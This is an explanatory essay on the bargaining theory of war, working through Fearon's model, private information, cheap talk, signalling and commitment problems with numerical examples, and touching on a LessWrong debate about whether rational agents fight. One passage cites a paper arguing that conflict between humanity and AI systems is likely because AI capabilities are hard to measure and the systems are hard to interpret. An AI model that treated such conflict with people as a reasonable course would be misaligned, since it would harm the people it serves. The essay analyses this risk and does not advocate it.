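# Why rational actors fight wars, and which causes better reasoning would remove

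## Why war between rational actors is a puzzle

The bargaining theory of war, from political science and game theory, describes war as a failed negotiation. Two governments quarrel over a province. They could divide it, or one could buy the other out, and both know that fighting would take lives and money. When the fighting ends, there will be some new division of the province. The puzzle is why the governments don't agree on that division at the start and keep what the war would have destroyed. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon 1995) gave this question its standard form, and later surveys and university courses still start from its model.

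In a 2017 discussion on LessWrong, an online forum where people write about decision theory and AI, one participant argued that any two sufficiently advanced agents would end up at war, because each could fake any evidence it offered about its goals, including its source code. A second commenter replied, "Sufficiently rational agents will never go to war." This commenter argued that war wastes resources, so two agents fight only if they disagree about who would win, in which case at least one of them is wrong. Sufficiently rational agents, the commenter said, will agree on the likely outcome and trade resources in that proportion.

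A third participant, who knew Fearon's work, replied that this overlooks commitment problems. Two agents can agree exactly on who would win, and their deal can still fall through because nothing will hold one of them to it later. The participant thought it unclear whether great intelligence would bring the power to make binding promises. They were also uneasy about setting private information aside, since an agent that may have to fight has good reason to overstate its strength.

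### The bargaining range

Jackson and Morelli (2009), in *The Reasons for Wars*, call an action rational if it maximises the actor's expected payoff among the available actions, given the actor's beliefs. A rational actor can therefore have false beliefs and immoral goals. Real leaders panic, hate and miscalculate, but Slantchev (2005), in *Causes of War*, a lecture for students of international relations, defends starting from actors who do none of this because they are the hardest case to explain. War is easy to explain when leaders are angry or mistaken. If clear-headed actors would fight too, then goodwill and mutual understanding will not be enough to prevent war.

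Fearon's model has two states, A and B, and one issue, which he represents as a line from 0 to 1. Each point x on the line is a possible settlement. A prefers x closer to 1, and B prefers it closer to 0. If the issue is territory, x is A's share and 1 − x is B's. *Rationalist theories of war* draws this with A's capital at 0, B's at 1, and the border at x.

Either side can fight instead of settling. Fearon represents war as a costly lottery: A wins with probability p, and the winner imposes its favourite settlement, so A ends up with everything or with nothing. Each side also pays for the war whatever the result, cA for A and cB for B. Take the simplest case, in which both sides care only about their average return. War is then worth

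p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − cA = p − cA

to A, and 1 − p − cB to B.

A prefers a settlement to war if its share, x, is more than p − cA. B prefers a settlement to war if its share, 1 − x, is more than 1 − p − cB, which means x is less than p + cB. Both therefore prefer any settlement between p − cA and p + cB to war, and this set of settlements is called the bargaining range. Its width is cA + cB, the combined cost of the war, whatever the value of p. A change in the balance of power moves the range along the line, possibly up against one end, but cannot close it. As long as fighting costs something, there is a peaceful settlement that both sides prefer to war.

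The costs in the model are relative to the stakes. Two states that have little to gain from beating each other count as having high costs, even if the war would do little damage.

Fearon illustrates the result with a sum of money, given here in points. The prize is worth 100, each side wins a war with probability 0.5, and war costs each side 20. Fighting is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 − 20 = 30 to each. Neither side will accept less than 30, so neither can hope for more than 70. Any split that gives each side more than 30 leaves both better off than war, and a side that gets exactly 30 is indifferent. Together, the two sides expect 60 from fighting over a prize worth 100. The other 40 is lost to the costs of fighting, so war is inefficient, and some settlement would have left both better off.

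Fearon argues that war is still a puzzle even when the leaders on both sides thought the gamble was worth the losses, as in the wars many historians describe as "wanted". A side that gains more than it loses by fighting could have done better by getting the same result without fighting.

The LessWrong commenter was right that a better deal exists, but the model does not single out which one. "Trade in that proportion" suggests a 50–50 split in the 100-point dispute, yet A does better with 65, and B still prefers the remaining 35 to a war worth 30. The two sides have 40 points to bargain over, and each wants most of them.

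### What the result assumes

Fearon's result requires both sides to accept that there is a true probability of victory, even if neither knows it. Their estimates may differ, but rational states understand that only one number can be correct, and hence that a bargaining range exists. But if the estimates are far enough apart, no division meets both sides' minimum demands. Suppose each side in the 100-point dispute puts its own chance of winning at 0.75. Each then expects 55 from war, so their minimum demands add up to 110. Fearon follows the game theorist John Harsanyi in holding that two rational agents with the same information should arrive at the same estimate, so a disagreement like this one must come from something that one side knows and the other does not. Another participant in the forum discussion pointed out that this assumes the agents started with the same prior beliefs, which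 good reasoning does not guarantee.

The model also assumes that states do not love risk, meaning they like a certain half of the prize at least as much as a coin flip for all or nothing. Risk aversion widens the range of deals that both sides prefer to war, and two risk-averse states would have such a range even if fighting did no damage. A love of risk can eliminate it. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning, its satisfaction equals the square of its share of the prize, and fighting reduces that satisfaction by 0.2. War is then worth 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 to each side, and a certain share must reach about 55 percent to be worth as much (0.55 squared is roughly 0.3). Two such leaders would together need about 110 percent of the prize, so no division satisfies both. Fearon doubts that many leaders have been like this, because anyone who keeps taking such gambles can expect to lose the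 state, though he allows that Hitler may be an exception.

The argument also assumes that the sides can divide the stakes as finely as a settlement requires. A dispute over which prince takes a throne does not seem to allow this, but Fearon thinks states can usually make such disputes divisible by adding money or other issues to the bargain.

The last assumption, which is easy to miss because Fearon puts it in a footnote, is that each state is a single actor that both decides on war and bears its costs. He says there that "rational unitary-actor explanations" would be a more accurate label for his subject. He also says he believes that leaders who enjoy the benefits of war while others suffer the costs are very important in practice, but he leaves them out.

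In *The puzzle of war*, an essay for non-specialists, Linch points out that an autocrat who cares nothing for his subjects would still rather settle than fight, since he can keep the proceeds. In the 100-point dispute, if A's ruler feels only 2 of the 20 points of cost, war is worth 48 to him, and B will still concede up to 70, so they can settle. A settlement may be impossible, however, when the ruler gains from the war itself. Linch's example is an invented head of government who fights to rally support and postpone an election. If such a ruler gains 25 points simply from being at war, war is worth 50 − 2 + 25 = 73 to him. B needs at least 30, so no split of the 100 points satisfies both.

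The same arithmetic applies to actors who value fighting for its own sake, out of hatred or for honour. Their cost of war is negative, and once their gain from fighting exceeds the rival's cost, no settlement remains that both sides prefer to war. Fearon sets such actors aside, and so does Slantchev, who could think of hardly any case in which people had not found war abhorrent. Leaders who profit from a war whose costs fall on others, and actors who like war, therefore lie outside the rationalist account in Fearon's sense, and better reasoning would not give them a reason to stop.

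Jackson and Morelli define bargaining failure more broadly. They include the gap between leaders' and populations' incentives, and disputes with many parties where every possible agreement can be derailed by some coalition. They also resist dismissing religious wars as irrational. The parties to the Thirty Years' War had religious motives, but they also wanted territory and autonomy, and in 1648 they reached a complicated settlement that sustained itself. Jackson and Morelli do exclude the leader who believes he is only the channel of a higher being, because no offer can satisfy him.

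### Why anarchy and expected gain do not explain war

One familiar explanation of war is anarchy, meaning that no authority stands above states, but anarchy does not remove the bargaining range. The international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz wrote in 1959 that war occurs "because there is nothing to prevent it". Fearon accepts that anarchy matters, and in his own account it is the reason some promises are worthless. By itself, it explains only why states are able to fight. In the 100-point dispute, no authority can prevent a war, yet both sides still do better with 50 points than with 30.

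Fearon makes a similar point about arms spirals, in which one state builds weapons for its own safety and frightens its neighbour into attacking. If the first state foresaw the attack, it had good reason to seek a deal. If it didn't, the war came from a miscalculation, and the puzzle is why the two governments could not clear it up by talking.

The other explanation is that a state goes to war when it expects to gain more than it loses, but this doesn't explain why the two sides fail to reach a settlement that is better for both. Slantchev gives an example in which two actors dispute territory worth $10 billion. A has a 65% chance of winning a war and would spend $2 billion on it, while B has a 35% chance and would spend $1 billion. A expects a profit of $4.5 billion from fighting and B expects $2.5 billion, so both expect to gain from war. But these profits total only $7 billion, so splitting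 the territory six to four would give each side $1.5 billion more than war would. A state's expected profit from war only determines the least it will accept in the talks.

Fearon finds three tenable explanations for that failure. The first is private information, where one side knows something about its own strength or willingness to fight that the other does not, and has an incentive to misrepresent it to get better terms. The second is a commitment problem, where both sides prefer some settlement to war, but one of them would later gain by breaking it and nothing can make that side keep the agreement. The third is an indivisible stake, which the sides cannot share in the proportions a settlement would need. Fearon regards this explanation as logically sound but seldom the real reason. He concedes that private information and anarchy are always present, so neither alone explains why one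 dispute ends in war and another does not. The explanation has to come from particulars, such as how fast power is shifting.

The cause of a war also affects its course. Jackson and Morelli reason that fighting reveals who is stronger, so a war that began because a side's strength was hidden can end in a bargain fairly soon, provided that the sides can trust each other to keep it. If they can't, the war may go on until one side wins or the costs become unbearable for everyone.

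### Four things "superior reasoning" might mean

"Sufficiently rational" runs together abilities that have different effects on these causes.

Better inference means drawing sounder conclusions from the information one already has. Two general staffs that read the same reports and estimate different odds of winning lack it. Fearon attributes such disagreements to bounded rationality and leaves them out of his theory, but he suspects that bounded rationality may cause more disagreements about military strength than secrets do. If secrets were the main cause, leaders who faced a stubborn rival should have concluded that the rival was stronger than they had thought, and he knew of no clear case of this in any international crisis. If he is right, better inference could prevent some real wars, though not the ones his theory covers.

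Better intelligence means learning more about the rival without the rival's help, for instance through spies or satellites. Verifiable disclosure means revealing private information in a form the other side can check. A credible commitment is a promise or threat that the other side can see will be carried out.

In game theory, a game consists of the players, the moves open to them, what each of them knows, and the payoffs. Better inference and better intelligence help an actor play well within the game it is in. Strictly, intelligence also changes the game, because it changes what a player knows, but it adds no new moves. Verifiable disclosure and credible commitment change the game by adding moves that the states in Fearon's basic model lack. Those states can announce anything, but they cannot prove their claims or bind themselves to a settlement.

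When pressed, the LessWrong commenter relied on the added moves, explaining that "sufficiently rational" was quite a high bar and that agents who met it should be able to commit themselves in advance. That definition makes the claim much easier to defend, but less informative about agents who are merely very good at reasoning. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, a paper that applies the bargaining model to conflict between people and AI systems of broadly human ability, is much more pessimistic. It argues that information failures and commitment problems are especially likely in such conflicts, partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure and the systems are hard to interpret.

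The commenter also sketched how two agents, A and B, might bargain when A has a hidden military advantage that it would lose by showing it. They agree on a procedure for checking A's claim, and B commits beforehand to concede a larger share if the check confirms it. The scheme depends on disclosure and commitment, and cleverness only helps the agents design it. Another participant objected that A reveals something merely by admitting that there is an advantage to check, and that the hidden advantage might be a way of cheating on commitments.

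## Private information: what the models say better reasoning can and cannot remove

### Disagreements that better inference would remove

The historian Geoffrey Blainey thought that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. Better reasoning would remove some of these disagreements. Fearon mentions that nationalist feeling can inflate leaders' hopes, and that war is so complex that analysts who study the same facts can differ about what a new weapon will do. By Harsanyi's principle, fully rational governments could still disagree only because of private information, such as how good a government's troops are or what an ally will fight for.

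In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann proved a related result about two people who start from the same prior beliefs and then learn different things. Their current estimates of an event's probability must be equal if those estimates are common knowledge, which means that each person knows both estimates, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. This holds even if neither person has revealed what they learned. Two rational governments with the same prior beliefs therefore cannot both openly estimate their own chance of victory at 0.75 and keep those estimates, because each should treat the other's confidence as evidence.

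Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, use a dice game to show how far this reasoning extends. Alice and Bob each roll a die, look only at their own number, and decide whether to bet that theirs is higher. If both accept, the winner gains 1, the loser loses 1, and a tie pays nothing. Each also pays a small fee. If either declines, there is no bet and no fee.

A naive Alice who rolls a 4 wants to bet, because her 4 beats three of Bob's possible numbers and loses to only two. But even a naive Bob accepts only with a 4 or higher, so if he accepts, Alice's 4 can at best tie, and she should decline. Bob should decline with a 4 for the same reason, so anyone still willing to bet has a 5 or a 6. A 5 can then at best tie, so players with a 5 should decline too. That leaves only players with a 6, who would tie and still have to pay the fee, so nobody bets.

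Fey and Ramsay prove that mutual optimism, in which each side privately expects to do better by fighting, cannot cause a war under certain conditions. Each side must be able to choose between standing firm and settling, war must break out only if both stand firm, and both must know it when it does. Averaged over all the situations in which war would break out, the two sides' chances of winning add up to 1, and so do the shares they would get by settling. Because war has costs, it leaves the two sides with less in total than settling would, so they cannot both expect to do at least as well by fighting.

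Fey and Ramsay show that the theorem also holds for fairly poor reasoners, such as leaders who ignore unwelcome news or fail to notice that the absence of a warning is informative, as long as they never rule out the truth. The theorem can fail if the two sides have different prior beliefs.

### Why perfect reasoners still risk war

The theorem depends on each side being able to stop a war by choosing to settle. Governments usually can't do this when a rival has decided to attack. In Fearon's model of private information, A makes a demand, and B either accepts it or fights.

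To see what this changes, go back to the 100-point dispute and make B's cost of war a secret. Both sides still agree that each would win with probability 0.5, and A's cost is still 20. All A knows about B's cost is that it lies somewhere between 0 and 40, with every value equally likely. If A demands x points for itself, B is left with 100 − x, while war is worth 50 minus B's cost. B therefore fights if its cost is less than x − 50, which happens with probability (x − 50)/40. A gets x if B accepts and an average of 30 if B fights, so its average return is

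x × [1 − (x − 50)/40] + 30 × (x − 50)/40.

| A's demand | Chance of war | A's average return |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% | 50.0 |
| 55 | 12.5% | 51.9 |
| 60 | 25% | 52.5 |
| 65 | 37.5% | 51.9 |
| 70 | 50% | 50.0 |

A does best by demanding 60. Demanding one more point would gain A that point in the 75 percent of cases where B accepts, or 0.75 on average. It would also raise the chance of war by 2.5 percentage points, and A gets 30 from war instead of 60 from peace, so the average loss is also 0.75. Raising the demand therefore benefits A only until it reaches 60. This is the risk-return trade-off, in which A accepts some chance of war in exchange for better terms in peace.

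War then breaks out a quarter of the time, whenever B's cost is below 10. Neither side has made a mistake. A has worked out the odds correctly, and a B with a cost of 5 is right to refuse, since it would get 40 by accepting and expects 45 from fighting. An even split would have left both better off, giving each 50, while A expects only 30 from war. A could always avoid war by demanding 50, since every B would accept. It demands 60 instead because that gives it 52.5 on average, even with the risk of war.

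Fearon proves this for a broad class of distributions. Whether A gambles depends partly on its own cost of war. In the example, A would demand only 50 if its cost were 40 or more, and when costs are small enough there is always some risk of war. The model is also a counterexample to Blainey's view, because the two sides agree completely about their relative strength and fight anyway.

A already draws the best possible conclusion from what it knows, so better intelligence can help here but better inference cannot. Suppose A's spies establish that B's cost is between 15 and 25. A then demands 65, which every such B accepts, and there is no war. Demanding one point more would bring a one-in-ten chance of losing 35 points. If the estimate is centred on 20, the risk of war disappears once A knows B's cost to within about 13 points either way.

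The peace comes at B's expense, however. A B with a cost of 20 used to get 40 and now gets 35. If A knew the cost exactly, it would demand 70, leaving B with 30, the same as B's value for war. No B in this model gains when A knows its cost exactly. Those with costs below 10 get their value for war either way, and the others lose whatever A's ignorance had left them. One side's effort to learn more therefore gives the other a reason to conceal more, and whether better intelligence reduces the risk of war depends on which side gets further ahead.

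### The argument over mutual optimism

In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), Slantchev and Tarar used the same trade-off to defend Blainey's idea against Fey and Ramsay. In their model, only B knows how strong it is. Suppose B would win with probability 0.75 if strong and 0.25 if weak, A thinks the two equally likely, and war costs each side 20. A strong B expects 55 from war, and a weak B 5.

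A can offer 55, which either type of B accepts, and keep 45. It can also offer 5, which a weak B accepts, leaving A with 95. A strong B rejects that offer and fights, and A expects only 5 from the war. If B is equally likely to be weak or strong, the low offer gives A 50 on average, so A makes it, and war follows half the time. A would make the generous offer only if it thought the chance of a strong B was above five in nine. War therefore occurs exactly when A is optimistic enough about B being weak to make the low offer and B is strong, which Slantchev and Tarar take as a natural definition of mutual optimism.

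Fey and Ramsay objected to models of this kind. Once B refuses the offer of 5, A knows that B is strong, so A would much rather offer 55 and keep 45 than fight a war worth 5 to A. On this view, A is no longer optimistic by the eve of the war, and the war happens only because the modeller gave A no chance to make another offer.

Slantchev and Tarar have two replies. The first is that a refusal need not remove all of A's optimism. Suppose war costs each side 10, and A thinks B is equally likely to have a 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 probability of winning. A's best offer is 15, which only the weakest B accepts. If B refuses, A learns that B is not the weakest kind, but its best next offer is 40, which the strongest B would also refuse. A therefore still risks war after drawing the right conclusion from the refusal.

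Slantchev and Tarar's other reply concerns the hotline itself. They model a dispute in which B would prefer war to the existing division but can fight only if A lets the talks end. In every equilibrium (a set of strategies from which neither side gains by departing alone), there is no war and A never concedes anything, so B gets less than it would expect from war. They call this result "substantively silly" and blame the assumption that one side can impose peace on another that wants to fight. They see the same assumption in Fey and Ramsay's theorem.

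Fey and Ramsay (2011) held to their view of mutual optimism in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*. They argued that in models where either side can start a war, war can occur without mutual optimism, and mutual optimism can occur without war.

Much of this is a disagreement about which mechanism should be named after Blainey. Fey and Ramsay said from the start that they did not think incomplete information was unimportant. The substantive question is whether a war needs the consent of both sides. If it does, better inference is enough to prevent wars of optimism, just as it stops Alice and Bob from betting. If one side can start a war alone, the uninformed side may still find it worthwhile to risk being attacked, however well both sides reason. Invasions suggest that one side usually can, although the victim can always surrender instead of fighting.

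### Why talking does not settle it

A could ask B to state its cost of war. Both would gain if the answer kept them from fighting, and nothing in the example prevents B from answering. Fearon adds this step to his model by letting B announce anything it likes before A moves. The announcement is cheap talk, which means that making it carries no direct penalty and commits neither side to anything.

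Letting B tell A its cost does not change the outcome. Suppose A demanded 50 from a B that claimed a low cost and 60 from the rest. Every B would then claim a low cost to get the smaller demand. A would learn nothing from the claim and would go back to demanding 60. The B with a cost of 5, which is telling the truth and would fight, cannot distinguish itself from the others, so the chance of war stays at 25 percent.

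Fearon proved this for every equilibrium in which A does not choose its demand at random, and conjectured that it holds for the rest. The result can fail in other settings. If similar disputes come up often enough, a state may tell the truth to protect its reputation, and in some economic models cheap talk usefully signals that a party is serious about negotiating.

A state may also want to look weaker than it is. If it publishes a war plan to prove the plan is good, its rival can prepare for it, and if it reveals that it is ready to fight, it may look like the aggressor. Fearon applies this reasoning to Japan's silence about its army before the war of 1904 and to Germany's evasions in July 1914. He admits that the theory of hiding strength was less developed than the theory of bluffing.

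To be believed, B has to do something that a less determined B would not want to copy. Fearon lists building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad, and making public commitments that would be embarrassing to abandon. Many of these acts are informative because they might start a war. Suppose B mobilises, and the mobilisation might accidentally lead to war. If B's cost of war is 8, it expects 42 from fighting, slightly more than the 40 it would get by giving in to a demand of 60. If its cost is 35, it expects only 15 from fighting. B's willingness to run the risk is therefore evidence that its cost is low.

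A signal is informative because it creates a danger that bluffers would be less willing to accept, so the danger has to be real. Fearon concludes that costly signals will not in general remove the risk of war and may even increase it. Slantchev and Tarar likewise call it a core finding of signalling research that an informative signal generally has to create a real risk of war. A more skilful strategist might choose better signals, but bluffers could also safely use any perfectly safe signal it found.

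Fighting can also signal strength. Jackson and Morelli expected a war over hidden strength to end fairly soon, because fighting reveals who is stronger. *Long Wars* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this. In its model, two players fight over a divisible resource until one collapses or they agree on a split. A militarily strong player insists on a large share, and its opponent concedes that share only after the strong player has fought long enough to convince it of that strength. A short fight would prove little, because a weak player could endure one too.

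Baliga and Sjöström show that the Coase conjecture fails in their setting, and they derive a lower bound on the war's average length. According to the conjecture, an uninformed bargainer who can keep revising its offers will soon concede nearly everything, so private information causes little delay. Their paper explains why wars that have already begun may have to be long. It does not show that better information would have prevented them, or that states which know more fight less.

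### What no bargaining procedure can guarantee

So far, the rules have favoured A, which makes a demand and leaves B to accept or fight. A negotiation with several rounds, simultaneous bids or a mediator might do better. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved a limit on all such designs in 1983.

Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem concerns a seller who owns a good and a buyer who may want it. Each knows privately what the good is worth to them, and the possible values overlap, so neither can be sure that a trade makes sense. Ideally, the good would change hands whenever the buyer values it more. Under the theorem, no procedure can guarantee this if both parties take part voluntarily, each acts in their own interest, and no outsider subsidises the deal. The buyer gains by understating the good's value and the seller by overstating it. To remove that temptation, a procedure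 must leave each of them enough of the gains from trade, and on average the two amounts add up to more than the trade produces.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) discuss costly conflict alongside this result in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a survey of how AI systems can fail when they interact. They argue that such failures come from strategic incentives rather than a lack of capability, so general advances in AI may not solve them by default.

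The theorem does not automatically apply to war, because the trade it describes may not be worth making, while in Fearon's model there is always a settlement that both sides prefer to war. When only B's cost is secret, always splitting the prize evenly guarantees peace, because B can't expect more than 50 from fighting, whatever its cost, and A expects 30. The 25 percent risk of war in the example arose because A was free to demand more than half.

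Secret strength is harder to deal with. Suppose that each side is privately either strong or weak, with equal probability. A strong side beats a weak one nine times in ten, two equals have even chances, and war costs each side 10. A strong side doesn't know what it is facing, so it expects

0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 50 − 10 = 60

from war. Now take any procedure that always ends in peace and has to accept each side's word about its strength. Each side will make whichever claim brings the larger average share, so a strong side can't do better on average than a weak one. The two sides' average shares add up to 100, which means that at least one side averages 50 or less. When that side happens to be strong, it prefers a war worth 60. No arrangement of rounds, bids or mediators gets around this.

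The result depends on the cost of war. If war cost each side 20, a strong side would expect only 50 from fighting, and an even split would be enough to keep the peace. Lower costs therefore make the problem worse. The result also depends on neither side being able to check the other's claims about its strength. If both sides could prove their strength, they could agree on 90–10 or 50–50 depending on their relative strength, and a strong side would average 70.

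### Whether more information means less war

In the example with A's spies, better information removed the risk of war. It does not always do so, because actors choose what to learn and their rivals respond to that choice.

*Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026) models two states, a proposer that makes a single offer and a receiver that accepts it or fights. The receiver does not know its own strength. Before the offer, it can pay to learn how well it would do in a war, for example through secret exercises or weapons tests, and the proposer can't see whether it has done so.

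If the proposer believes that the receiver has not learned what war is worth to it, the proposer's best offer equals the receiver's average payoff from war. That offer also gives the receiver the strongest reason to learn. Suppose war is worth either 15 or 45 to the receiver, with equal probability, so the proposer offers the average, 30. A receiver that learns the true value accepts the offer when war is worth 15 and fights when it is worth 45. It averages 37.5, which is 7.5 more than it would get by staying ignorant, before subtracting the cost of learning. If the proposer offered 40, the gain from learning would be only 2.5. By offering no more than the receiver expects from war, the proposer pushes it to acquire the private information that can lead to war.

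The risk of war depends on how hard it is for the receiver to learn its own strength. When learning is very hard, the receiver never tries, both sides are equally ignorant, and there is peace. When learning is easy, the receiver always does it, and war breaks out if it turns out to be stronger than the offer allows for. The risk is highest in between, where the receiver learns only some of the time and the proposer must guess whether its opponent is informed.

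Gibilisco and colleagues find that this happens in different ways, depending on how uncertain the receiver's strength is compared with the costs of war. When the uncertainty is small, the proposer offers more to a receiver that may be informed, and only a receiver that has learned its own strength ever fights. As learning becomes more costly, the receiver learns less often, which by itself makes war less likely. But the proposer also offers less, which raises the chance of war by more. When the uncertainty is large, the proposer sometimes makes a low offer suited to an informed receiver. An uninformed receiver rejects it because war seems better on average, and an accidental war follows. If the receiver had learned its strength, it might have found that it was weak and accepted.

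For the same reason, greater uncertainty about strength can sometimes bring more peace, because it leads the receiver to check more often. Gibilisco and colleagues find this only when the uncertainty is large and mainly concerns the receiver's own costs. If it concerns who would win, more uncertainty means more war, as the conventional view holds. The accidental wars also occur only if the proposer can't tell whether the receiver has checked, since a proposer that knew the receiver had not checked would make an offer the receiver would accept. Still, the model gives a reason to doubt that war always becomes less likely as a state learns more about itself. When the cost of learning falls from prohibitive to moderate, the risk of war rises, and a further fall only partly reverses the increase.

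Mattsson, Berker and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about advice in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (October 2026). They consider a defender, an attacker, and an AI that wants the defender to do well and knows facts the defender doesn't. They construct games in which the AI's presence leaves the defender worse off, even though the AI is competent and honest. The players in these attack games cannot settle, so the results do not measure the risk of war.

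In one of the games, the AI privately advises the defender. The world is in one of two equally likely states, and the defender can guess which or decline to guess. If it guesses wrong, it loses 10. Without the AI, the defender declines, the attacker chooses its best move against a defender who declines, and the defender gets 3. With the AI, the attacker knows that the defender will guess correctly and switches to a different move. Guessing correctly is still the defender's best response, but the defender now gets only 2.

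Public advice can do far more damage. In another game the defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the attacker chooses between a major attack, a minor attack and none. An attacker that can't tell which defender it faces chooses the minor attack, which gives either type of defender a payoff of 2. If an AI can publish proof of the defender's condition, it will do so when the defender is strong, because the attacker then stays away and the defender gets 3. The attacker therefore takes silence as a sign of weakness, so a weak defender suffers a major attack and loses 10 whether or not the AI publishes. The defender's average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5, while the attacker's rises from 1.5 to 2.5.

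The AI would do better to stay silent in both cases, but once it has seen that the defender is strong, silence no longer serves the defender. Mattsson and colleagues point out that the defender would lose nothing if the AI could commit in advance to saying nothing informative. If the AI can't commit, the attacker has no reason to believe it will stay silent.

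## Commitment problems and indivisible stakes: war between actors who know everything

Suppose A and B know each other's strength, costs and aims, agree on each side's chance of winning a war, and reason without error. Better inference or intelligence could not help them, but they may still fight if they face a commitment problem.

Fearon distinguishes commitment problems from ordinary mistrust. In his models of commitment, each side can see the other's motives, which never change, so it can work out exactly when the other would break a promise. Writers on arms spirals, by contrast, usually suppose that states distrust each other because they can't see each other's motives or because those motives may change.

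### Preventive war

A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. The historian A. J. P. Taylor thought that every war between Europe's great powers from 1848 to 1918 began this way. The usual explanation is that the declining state would rather fight now than be attacked later. Fearon objects that a later war would be costly for the rising state too, so it would have little reason to attack. The rising state, while still weak, also has good reason to buy off its rival. The usual explanation therefore doesn't show why the two can't agree on a series of concessions.

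Fearon models a dispute between two states, A and B, over many periods. In each period, A demands a share of a prize worth 1 per period, and B either accepts or goes to war. Whoever wins a war keeps the whole prize in every later period. Both states value the future less than the present, so a payoff in the next period counts for δ times the same payoff now, where δ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Holding the whole prize forever is therefore worth 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ).

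A would win a war now with probability p1. From the next period on, A would win with the higher probability p2. Once A is stronger, it will demand so much that B is only just willing to accept, which leaves B with the value of a war fought at the new odds. B foresees this. The best that A can do for B is to give it the entire prize in the first period, so peace is worth at most

1 + δ × [(1 − p2)/(1 − δ) − cB]

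to B, where cB is B's cost of war. Attacking immediately is worth (1 − p1)/(1 − δ) − cB. Comparing the two and simplifying shows that B attacks if

δ × p2 − p1 > cB × (1 − δ)².

With a discount factor of 0.9, the prize is worth 10 in total. The odds are even at first, and war costs B 2, a fifth of the prize, so war is worth 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3 to B. The right-hand side of the condition is 0.02, so B attacks if A's chance of winning will rise above about 0.578.

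Suppose A's chance of winning a war will rise from 0.5 to 0.8. War will then be worth 0.2 × 10 − 2 = 0 to B, and A will be able to take everything. The most B can get from peace is the whole prize for the one period before the shift, worth 1. B therefore attacks now, since war now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3 to it. An enforceable even split would have given each side 5, and A would gladly promise one, since A also expects only 3 from war if its cost is 2. But both know that A could break the promise once it is stronger, because B would then accept whatever A left it.

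B fights here partly because the two sides agree about how their relative strength will change. B fears the peace it would have to accept later, not an attack by A. Fearon illustrates this with the 1991 war over Kuwait. Nobody expected Iraq to invade the United States, but the United States relied on oil, and controlling more of it would have given Iraq leverage.

B also has a commitment problem. If it could bind itself to fight later over any share much below 0.4 per period, A would concede roughly that share, because war would be worth only 0.6 per period to A. B could then expect about 4.6 from waiting and would not attack. But when the time came, war would be worth nothing to B, so it would accept even a small share, and A would not believe the threat.

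A can also keep the peace by limiting its own growth, and Fearon points out that this can be in a rising state's interest. If A's chance of winning rose only to 0.55, A would demand 0.75 per period from then on. B's remaining quarter would be worth 2.25 today, and A could bring B's total up to 3 by taking only 0.25 in the first period. A would end up with 7, far more than it would get from being attacked. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation", in which states that gained territory were expected to let their rivals gain some too, in this way.

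The limit has to last, though, and B has to be able to see that it will. A promise to stop growing is no better than a promise to share if A can resume growing next year. Giving up a province or destroying a factory is more convincing because either one takes time to reverse.

### Patience is not skill

The discount factor measures how much an actor cares about the future, not how well it reasons, so a brilliant strategist may care only about this year. Only the discount factor varies in the table. The odds start even, and B's cost is a fifth of the total stake.

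| Discount factor | B attacks if A's later chance of winning exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | never attacks |
| 0.7 | never attacks |
| 0.8 | 0.675 |
| 0.9 | 0.578 |
| 0.99 | 0.507 |

Patience makes this cause of war worse. With a discount factor of 0.5, the whole stake is worth 2 and war is worth 0.6 to B. A can offer B the entire prize for the first period, which is worth 1, so B stays at peace even if A is about to become unbeatable. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first period is only a hundredth of the stake, so even offering B all of it can't make up for what B will lose.

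Better forecasting, which is part of better inference, can also lead to war. B attacks only because it foresees the shift in power. If B overlooked A's growth, it would accept the early concessions and later lose nearly everything without a war.

The thresholds in the table also depend on who sets the terms after the shift. Fearon lets A make every demand, so B gets none of the savings from avoiding war. If B set the terms from the second period on, A would settle for 0.6 per period when its chance of winning was 0.8, and B would expect 4.6 from waiting. With a discount factor of 0.9, B would then attack only if A's chance would rise above about 0.978. A shift from 0.5 to 0.8 causes war in Fearon's version only because the rising state can't commit to offering B better terms later.

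### Preemptive war

A first strike can also shift power quickly, and a preemptive war is one started to gain that advantage. Fearon compares the problem to two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot.

In this version of the earlier 100-point dispute, war still costs each side 20, and whoever strikes first wins with probability 0.75. If both strike at once, each has an even chance of winning. The two sides have agreed to split the prize equally. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

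| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 50, 50 | 5, 55 |
| **A strikes** | 55, 5 | 30, 30 |

If B waits, A gets 55 by striking and 50 by waiting. If B strikes, A gets 30 by striking too and 5 by waiting. Each side therefore strikes whatever it expects the other to do, and both get 30, though both would have preferred 50. No other division prevents this, because each side needs at least 55 to be willing to wait, and there are only 100 points to share. In general, no division is stable if the first striker's advantage, meaning the gap between A's chance of winning when it strikes first and when B does, exceeds the combined costs of war as a share of the prize. Here the gap is 0.5 and the combined costs are 0.4.

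Repeated dealings often sustain cooperation because each side can punish the other for cheating. Fearon argues that repetition cannot sustain it here, because the victim of a successful first strike may not survive to retaliate.

Suppose the advantage were smaller, and the first striker won with probability 0.65. Striking a peaceful rival would then bring 45, less than the 50 from waiting, so each side would attack only if it expected the other to attack. Fearon doubts that two rational states would have much trouble avoiding war here, since they need only reassure each other and neither gains by lying. Clear reasoning and communication are enough when mutual fear is the only problem, but not when each side would attack a rival it knew to be peaceful.

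Fearon shows that "offensive advantage" in other senses does not create a commitment problem. If attacking merely costs less than defending, there are fewer stable settlements, but some remain. If new weapons make total victory and total defeat more likely and small gains less likely, states that care most about survival may find war less attractive, which can widen the bargaining range.

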